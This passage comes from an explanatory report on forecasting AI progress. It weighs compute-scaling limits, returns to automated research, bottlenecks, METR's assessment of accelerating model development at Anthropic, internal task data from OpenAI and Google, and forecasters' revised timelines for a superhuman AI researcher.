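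They then used OpenAI's projection of its spending on computing power, which grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. With that slowdown, AI would manage month-long software tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. The same milestone at 80% reliability would come seven years later than the trend implies.

The delay might be much shorter for AI that can do a month of work. Whitfill and colleagues started from the seven-month doubling time, but at the faster rates since 2024, the 50% horizon would reach a month in 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would then mostly affect longer tasks and higher reliability. The recent speed-up is also a problem for the model, because something else must have contributed unless growth in computing power sped up just as much.

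The model leaves out the main reason to expect an acceleration. It treats experimental computing power as the only input to research, so adding researchers, human or artificial, would make no difference. An appendix adds human researchers, and progress there slows less if their numbers keep growing quickly. The estimate is useful if computing power is the binding limit on progress, but it provides no evidence that it is.

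### Ord's argument about reinforcement learning

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, thinks companies have already used up one cheap source of progress, the scaling up of pre-training. OpenAI increased pre-training about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, but Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that this kind of growth has since stalled. From late 2024, companies relied more on reinforcement learning, which taught models to reason at length before answering. A company can now improve results by doing more of this training or by letting the finished model think for longer. Running a finished model is called inference, and it costs money each time the model is used.

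Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares the effects of using more computation to answer questions and using more to train the model, based on a chart OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. When o1 used 100 times as much computation to answer, its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much reinforcement learning to train it, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, improved at roughly that rate, from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

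Reinforcement learning is inefficient because it gives a model little information to learn from. In pre-training, the model gets a correction after every word, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of words and then learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that a model gets between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training than it does in pre-training.

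Companies could afford to scale up reinforcement learning because they began with so little of it. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase from o1 to o3 raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. But once a company spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point in July 2025. Ord estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. In October 2025 he thought companies might be able to afford one more tenfold increase, but would then have to rely mostly on longer and more expensive thinking.

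Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including that harder tasks often need longer answers. Its main reply is that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million. Each of its tokens cost more, but the whole test cost about a third as much. Epoch estimates that the cost generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

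Epoch also doubts Ord's figure of 10,000, which he read off a chart with few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis. In another study, which used far less computing power, one method of reinforcement learning improved scores more than twice as steeply as another. OpenAI had little reason to use computing power efficiently when reinforcement learning was such a small part of its costs, so later models may have gained more from the same increase.

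Epoch's evidence on cost is a good reason not to expect capable AI to stay expensive. It is weaker evidence about the frontier, because a fall in the price of last year's abilities doesn't show that a company can afford next year's. Still, if the savings carry over to new tasks, a five- to tenfold annual fall in price would offset the cost of Ord's hundredfold increase in thinking within two to three years. Not all of the savings will carry over, because some come from shorter reasoning on familiar problems, and Epoch warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones are often brittle on other tasks.

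The slowdown Ord described hadn't shown up in the best scores by September 2026, eleven months after his essay. Epoch's index was still rising at close to its usual rate. However, the index doesn't distinguish between gains from better training and gains from longer answers, which users pay for.

### When AI does the research

If AI could do all the research that now needs people, slower growth in computing power would matter less. Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated workforce one company could run. OpenAI has enough chips to produce about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by that figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way. This assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing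 power than today's systems, and that the company used all its capacity for research.

A large workforce would speed up research once. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to make the next one come sooner. Economists often describe this with an equation for growth:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>−β</sup>

Here *A* is the level of the software, *R* is the amount of research effort, and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If it is below 1, some of the extra effort is wasted, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better.

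Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers, so *R* is proportional to *A*. Substituting *A* for *R* gives:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>

Researchers usually compare λ and β as a ratio, λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. If the ratio is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls, and if it is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate.

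If β is 1, each doubling of the software takes 0.87 times as long as the one before when λ is 1.2, and 1.15 times as long when λ is 0.8. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, then after about two and a half years progress would be ten times as fast with λ at 1.2 and half as fast with λ at 0.8. Raising λ from 0.8 to 1.2 therefore changes the forecast from a gentle slowdown to an intelligence explosion.

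### Estimates of the returns

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates of λ/β for three areas of AI research, which have central values from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

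The data behind these values are weak. The 90% credible intervals for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each area. That count can leave out people in neighbouring fields who contributed, or include people who didn't.

Computing power is a bigger problem because it grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the gains counted as the result of researchers' work may have come from having more chips. That would make the true returns lower than the estimates. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, such as better tools and further training, and including them could raise the returns. The studies also measure how efficiently companies train models, but the number of automated researchers depends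 on how efficiently companies run them.

The value of 1.40 for λ is oddly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, although people working in parallel usually duplicate some of their work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the stepping-on-toes parameter for that reason. One would expect a high λ if the researchers were also getting more chips. If λ were 0.7 and the ratio stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference between λ and β determines how soon the acceleration becomes dramatic.

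The result also depends on the starting pace. Software that doubles every four and a half months improves more than sixfold a year. At the older estimate of threefold a year, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two and a half years even with Chan and colleagues' values. Their equation also fails over longer periods, because it gives infinite progress after about 19 months. They accept that physical limits must eventually push the returns below 1. Economists have tested equations of this kind against growth of a few per cent a year, which is very different from a tenfold increase.

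### Bottlenecks

The equation assumes that AI can do everything research requires. Suppose instead that AI can speed up only 80 days of a 100-day project. If AI does that work ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, a 3.6-fold speed-up. If AI does it a hundred times as fast, the project still takes almost 21 days. However fast AI becomes at that work, the other 20 days remain, so the total speed-up stays below fivefold.

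Several parts of AI research could make up that stubborn fifth. Long training runs take months no matter how clever the researchers are, and experiments need chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides research tasks into those that AI can do and those that only humans can. Running more copies of the same AI wouldn't help with the human-only tasks, which need a more capable system.

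The usual reply is that this fifth can shrink. Researchers organise their work around whatever is plentiful, and they would reorganise it if thinking became abundant. They could plan experiments more carefully and run fewer of them, or test an idea on small models and predict how it would work on large ones. They could also keep improving an existing model instead of waiting for a new training run. If such changes cut the 20 days that faster thinking alone can't shorten to five, the limit on the total speed-up would rise from five to 20. There would still be a bottleneck, but the limit would depend on how much of that work researchers can replace.

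Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power. If it is high, a company that is short of chips can make up for them with more research labour. If it is close to zero, the company needs the two in fixed proportions, much as a taxi firm needs a driver for each car. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity in two ways and got opposite results. In the baseline model, computing power and research labour were strong substitutes, so AI could keep speeding up research without more chips. The other model assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models. In that model the elasticity was close to zero, and an intelligence explosion driven by software alone looked unlikely.

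Better software doesn't solve the problem in the second model. It lets experiments use less computing power, but it also makes the largest models more powerful, so the experiments have to grow again. The main question is whether small experiments give reliable information about large models. Researchers already predict some results from very small models, but other ideas work only at large scale. Whitfill and Wu had to construct their figures for wages and research computing power from limited data, and they propose randomised experiments to get a better answer.

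Cunningham and colleagues describe a bottleneck that would let AI progress speed up for a while and then slow again. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI eliminated the computation that step needs, training would become only twice as efficient. The resulting spurt of growth would end unless AI also learned to improve the other step. They expect AI to help most with changes that are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing a new kind of model.

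The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, gives a sense of how much effort such improvements take. The Decoder reports that METR studied 82 improvements that together made training 33 times as fast, an average of just over 4% each. Each 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed, so doubling the speed would take around 1,100 hours. AI agents had made only small contributions. They started from a record that people had already optimised heavily, which made further gains harder, but a task with such a clear score should suit AI well.

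### Davidson's models

In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, AI takes over research gradually, rather than all at once as in the simple equation. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, including the work of improving software and chips. Research then speeds up, which raises effective compute and allows AI to do more tasks. Investors also spend more as AI becomes more useful. In this kind of model, progress can speed up well before AI does all the research, but the tasks that still need people slow it down.

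In 2026, Davidson, Basil Halperin and two other economists extended this approach to a network of technologies that improve one another. Software and chips can sustain an acceleration together even if neither could alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of new discoveries by 0.6% in software and 0.5% in chips, and a 1% improvement in chips raises it by 0.6% in chips and 0.5% in software. If both improve by 1%, the rate of discovery in each rises by 1.1%, which is more than the initial improvement, so progress accelerates. With more technologies, progress accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the table of effects, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, exceeds 1.

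Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, report that in this model, automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion despite bottlenecks. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. A feedback loop through chips would be slower than one through software alone, since a company can use a better model in its research almost immediately but may need years to build a factory.

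### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project uses a more detailed model with three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. In the second, it automates research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running. In the third, AI does the research and progress can speed up sharply. In all three stages, the pace of research depends on how well a company chooses its experiments and how many it can run, which depends on both labour and computing power.

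The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, which could replace a company's software engineers. The model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute is needed to reach this point, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds company revenue and coding uplift as measures.

A simpler version of the uplift method uses only three numbers. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast, and that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, so this method puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028.

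The date depends heavily on the first two of his present-day numbers. Anthropic's staff reported about a fourfold uplift in April 2026, and their answers, adjusted for one unusually strong model, imply a doubling time of about three and a half months. Starting from those figures in August gives a date of about May 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for present uplift, based on a METR study, is 1.04, which gives spring 2030 with his five-month doubling time. Kokotajlo and his colleagues found it encouraging that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. But all three grew during the same boom, so all three could be misleading in the same way.

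Small changes to the model have also moved its dates by years. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027, largely because AI speeds up research less before that point in the newer model. The August 2026 version made very fast take-offs less likely by including the time companies need to train a new model before they benefit from better software. In the model, growth in computing power and staff also slows in later years, so if AI narrowly misses a milestone in the 2020s, reaching it may take much longer.

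The three forecasters who use this model still disagreed. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. They have since revised their forecasts in response to new data from Anthropic. The later stages depend even more on judgement. People can observe how much better the best human researchers are than ordinary ones at choosing experiments, but they have never seen that skill far beyond the human range and can only guess how much it would help.

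### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop as it stands, before full automation. They broke it into three links. Better methods make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better methods. If the strengths of the three links multiply to more than 1, progress accelerates even if outside inputs, such as staff or chips, don't grow.

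For the first link, they use Epoch's index and estimate that doubling effective compute adds about four and a half points. For the last, they divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. They put both at threefold a year, so the ratio is 1. The middle link must therefore turn a doubling of efficiency into a doubling of research effort, which means each of the four and a half index points must add about 15% to research effort.

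They then roughly estimated how much each point has added to engineers' speed so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on that speed. If AI now makes engineers four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point has added about 9%. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about 50%, and the acceleration dies out. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Coding is also only part of research, so the true gain per point is probably lower still.

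This is a reasonable argument that the loop wasn't self-sustaining on average over that period, but it is weaker evidence about the present, because an average over 16 points hides any recent change. If AI had produced the whole fourfold gain over the last eight points, each point would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect of each point has been increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

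The threshold depends on the disputed efficiency figures. If methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, and research effort still triples, each point needs to add only about 7%, so the rough estimate of 9% would be enough. If methods improve 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to about 18%. Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They know of many possible bottlenecks but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

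An acceleration could also be limited to certain abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help with AI research from the broader ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the first kind. AI could get rapidly better at writing and testing training code, where it can quickly check its results, while improving slowly at work that depends on judgement or on data from the physical world. The acceleration might eventually spread if better research agents found a way for models to learn such work from much less data. Until then, progress could speed up enormously inside an AI company while most of its customers noticed little difference.

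## Evidence from inside the AI companies

If AI is speeding up AI research before it changes much else, the first signs should appear in the AI companies' own records. In autumn 2026, METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. OpenAI and Google published figures on how often their AI agents succeed at internal research tasks, and these look much less dramatic.

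### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

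*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code written and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive even for METR.

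Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised if the true rate were around 1.3 or 3 times as fast. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team.

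### The 1.9-fold estimate

The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's estimate includes three models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that they are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that including them is why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. People outside Anthropic can't test these models, so they can't check the part of the trend that raised the estimate.

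METR also repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and the results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A result of 1.1 would leave almost no acceleration to explain. However, most results were near two, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its abilities, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. Rodriguez adds a third, that Anthropic was catching up. This third explanation matters most for forecasting, because the gains from copying or rediscovering what rivals already know end once a company draws level with them. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*,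 thinks catching up explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. The industry's best public score has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024, which also fits that view.

Toby Ord has a different objection. He points out that Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for the jump, he gets an acceleration of about 1.4. METR's figure for all developers is the same, but only by coincidence.

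Anthropic's earlier figures give a rough idea of how much the jump could matter. Its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend. Growth 1.9 times as fast would add almost 26 points in a year. Without the 5.8-point jump, the gain would be about 20 points, roughly 1.5 times the old rate.

If Ord is right, the models after Mythos Preview should have stayed a constant distance above the old line. thezvi accepts that the public models could fit that description but argues that the unreleased ones don't, because they keep getting further above the line. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR didn't rely mainly on the index, which is just the part of its evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, set out to cast doubt on METR's result using public data and says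 he ended up convinced of it.

A moderate acceleration therefore looks likely, and a doubling is plausible but less certain. All these estimates are for tasks whose answers are easy to check.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress, which would be a smaller share of the company's total progress. If Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit, or 40% of the year's total.

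METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute was still growing, but no faster than before. Rodriguez also points out that the index began to climb more steeply around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours. She argues that a wave of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted.

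METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause later. That could well be right, but if so, the date when the speed-up began is little evidence of how much AI is contributing now.

Progress has also sped up recently without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures had clearly accelerated, because of reasoning models. A new training method can raise scores quickly for a year or two, whether people or AI invent it.

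By Naam's account, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't establish how much of the gain came from AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, experiments and running its own models as research assistants.

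The last of these fits both explanations. If Anthropic pays for ten times as many Claude agents and research speeds up, an economist can correctly attribute the speedup to spending, and METR can correctly attribute it to AI. But an acceleration that depends on larger budgets will slow when the budgets stop growing, while one that comes from each agent becoming more useful may continue on the same budget.

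### Staff estimates of their own productivity

The assessment cites informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Infobae reports two of its reasons: people put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person isn't the same as an acceleration of the whole company. If coding takes up half of an engineer's day, writing code 12 times as fast gets the whole day's work done only about 1.8 times as fast. Even that gain may do little for the company if the engineer's experiments then have to wait for chips.

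METR had objected to Anthropic's staff surveys before. In its May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a separate METR (2026) survey that month, respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI tools, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. When AI makes a task faster, people do more of it, including work that wasn't worth doing before, so speed can rise much more than value.

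Counts of code are less subjective but no easier to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's output, provided that each line of code is as useful as before and the code is no more verbose. Others at METR disagree with him.

In interviews with METR, one researcher credited AI with very promising research directions, because staff could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. Interviewees said Claude was speeding up research mainly as an assistant. It couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though several researchers had seen early signs that it soon might.

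### Redacted evidence and possible bottlenecks

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of research progress, forecasts for future models and details of possible bottlenecks.

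METR accepts that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Even the full report might not settle the matter. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to combine it.

The redactions matter most for judging bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of training compute, experimental compute, data or algorithmic ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view. Public data hasn't settled whether experiments will run short of chips. Anthropic's records could help to settle this, but readers can see only METR's conclusion.

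Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and that rivals could learn from them how to go faster. This is a sensible reason to hide a training method but a weaker one to hide how much of the acceleration METR attributes to each stage of training, though even that could help a competitor decide where to look.

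Anthropic also cancelled one part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between safety and improving capabilities.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has set a threshold at which it plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place. Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) stated in August that the company was below this threshold.

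In the public version of that report, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

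No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish a figure of 1.97 from two. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

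On the day METR published its assessment, McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would share its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood against its safety policy. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in its IPO filing that it has crossed the threshold. The company based this on its current pace and what it expects from its next models, and was still evaluating the implications. The filing makes it harder to dismiss METR's finding as an outsider's mistake, but it presumably draws on the same internal data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

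### Real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published more about how its agents perform in everyday research. In September 2026, it released monthly estimates for January to July of how often its agents succeeded at tasks of different lengths inside the company. In November, it published a longer series with a revised method. Google published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but it covers only one period, so it can't show how fast Google's agents are improving.

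Naam used both sets of data to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He puts it at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure above what the data gives directly, to allow for researchers setting ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

Those lengths are far shorter than forecasts based on benchmarks would suggest. Naam used the Epoch index scores of the same companies' models to estimate their 80% time horizons on METR's measure. His estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. He calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by more than a hundredfold.

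Part of the 33-fold gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project. If that accounts for a factor of ten, Naam's upper estimate, the remaining gap is about 3.3-fold at OpenAI and 4.1-fold at Google. At one doubling every four months, agents would close it in seven or eight months.

Another part of the gap may come from extrapolation. Thirty-three times 16 minutes is almost nine hours, but METR directly estimated Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3.1 hours. Using that estimate reduces the gap to about twelvefold, but this understates it, since OpenAI's agents in October were probably more capable than Mythos Preview had been in the spring.

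Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, which would mean that waiting a few months won't close it. He finds that OpenAI's 80% time horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict.

OpenAI's figures for longer tasks are more encouraging. Its agents' success rate on two- to four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. If success falls with task length as it does on METR's curve for Mythos Preview, the agents' time horizon grew about 3.5-fold, doubling roughly every four months, which matches the recent benchmark trend. The two results can both be right, because they cover different months and different levels of reliability. For instance, most of the rise on longer tasks could have come before June.

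### Why scores and success at work can diverge

Anthropic's index rose about twice as fast as before, while OpenAI's agents gained little at the 80% level in the summer and early autumn. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic sped up and OpenAI didn't. Anthropic hasn't published success rates on its own tasks in as much detail as OpenAI, which Naam calls irresponsible for a company that says it will soon double its pace.

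But a benchmark index and a success rate could also diverge at a single company. The people who build a benchmark remove tasks with unclear instructions or broken tools, but such tasks are common in everyday work, and a few of them can sharply reduce an 80% time horizon. If a model has a 50% horizon of four hours on clean tasks, and its success rate falls with task length as Mythos Preview's does, its 80% horizon on those tasks would be about 46 minutes. If 15% of tasks were instead impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, the model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it could do only when they take nine minutes or less.

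The 50% horizon would fall much less, from four hours to about 2.6. If a fifth of tasks were impossible, the model could not reliably complete 80% of them at any length, however capable it became. Naam's adjustment for bad tasks therefore matters a great deal, and the 80% figure may depend as much on how researchers give instructions as on what the model can do.

Impossible tasks can explain a constant gap, but a growing gap requires something that changes over time. Researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve. In June, a researcher might give an agent only routine tasks that take a person an hour, and in October, tasks that take a person just as long but require judging which experiment to run. The success rate could then stay the same even as the agents got better. But researchers may also learn which tasks agents fail at and stop assigning them, which would raise the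 success rate.

The other possibility is that models are improving faster at the easily checked problems in benchmarks than at the rest of research. METR lists AECI's reliance on such problems as a reason its estimate may be too high. METR also says the index may be too low because AI's real-world effects have sometimes grown faster than AECI. Rodriguez's example is mathematics, where progress on benchmarks hasn't sped up much even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

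Testing each new model on the same set of real tasks would distinguish between these explanations better than either current measure does. If a company gave each model the same unfinished projects from last spring, any improvement would come from the model rather than from a change in what people asked it to do.

### Research that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how automated each piece was.

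Claude could lead 26% of the work without having replaced a quarter of Anthropic's researchers, because people could still be making nearly all the decisions that determine whether a new model is better. METR found that Claude couldn't yet make the most important contributions alone, which suggests that the work it leads tends to be less important.

Some forecasters have extended this trend. thezvi reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation by the end of that year is plausible. The date depends on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% to 26% over six months would reach 90% around the end of 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two points would reach 90% by early 2027, because it is steepest in the middle. Both assume that the last tenth of research is no harder to automate than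 the work Claude already leads.

An outside test by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gives a reason to doubt that. They took research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

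The test is a useful check because its judges had already worked on the same questions, and the papers weren't public, so the models couldn't copy them. But it covers only two cases and uses older models than those behind METR's estimate. It supports the view that by mid-2026 AI had mastered much of the engineering in research but not the judgement, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR in the autumn.

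### The AI Futures Project's move to 2027

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast five days after METR published its assessment, which was the largest single influence on the change. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group member who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that one would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

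They estimate that METR's findings imply AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast. This is about what follows if progress is 1.9 times as fast as it used to be and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). They estimate that this puts reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

Speeding up progress 1.7-fold takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power. If the pace of research were the square root of labour times computing power, so that both mattered equally, employees would have to become about 2.9 times as productive to speed it up that much.

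Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Forecast arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the gains in productivity that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the levels of automation that Anthropic reports | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift from each point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
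| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming that software alone can sustain an acceleration | some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, using only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them use Anthropic's data and the second relies on the kind of staff estimate that METR considered very weak. But some of the simple methods leave out the extra speed that further automation would bring, so they could underestimate the speed of progress.

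The full model gives the earliest date and depends most directly on the 1.7 figure. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The group kept only the runs in which it happened. In most of these runs, AI was already about as good in September as a typical human researcher at choosing experiments. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, because the speed-up grew more slowly in the runs that met this requirement than in most of the others.

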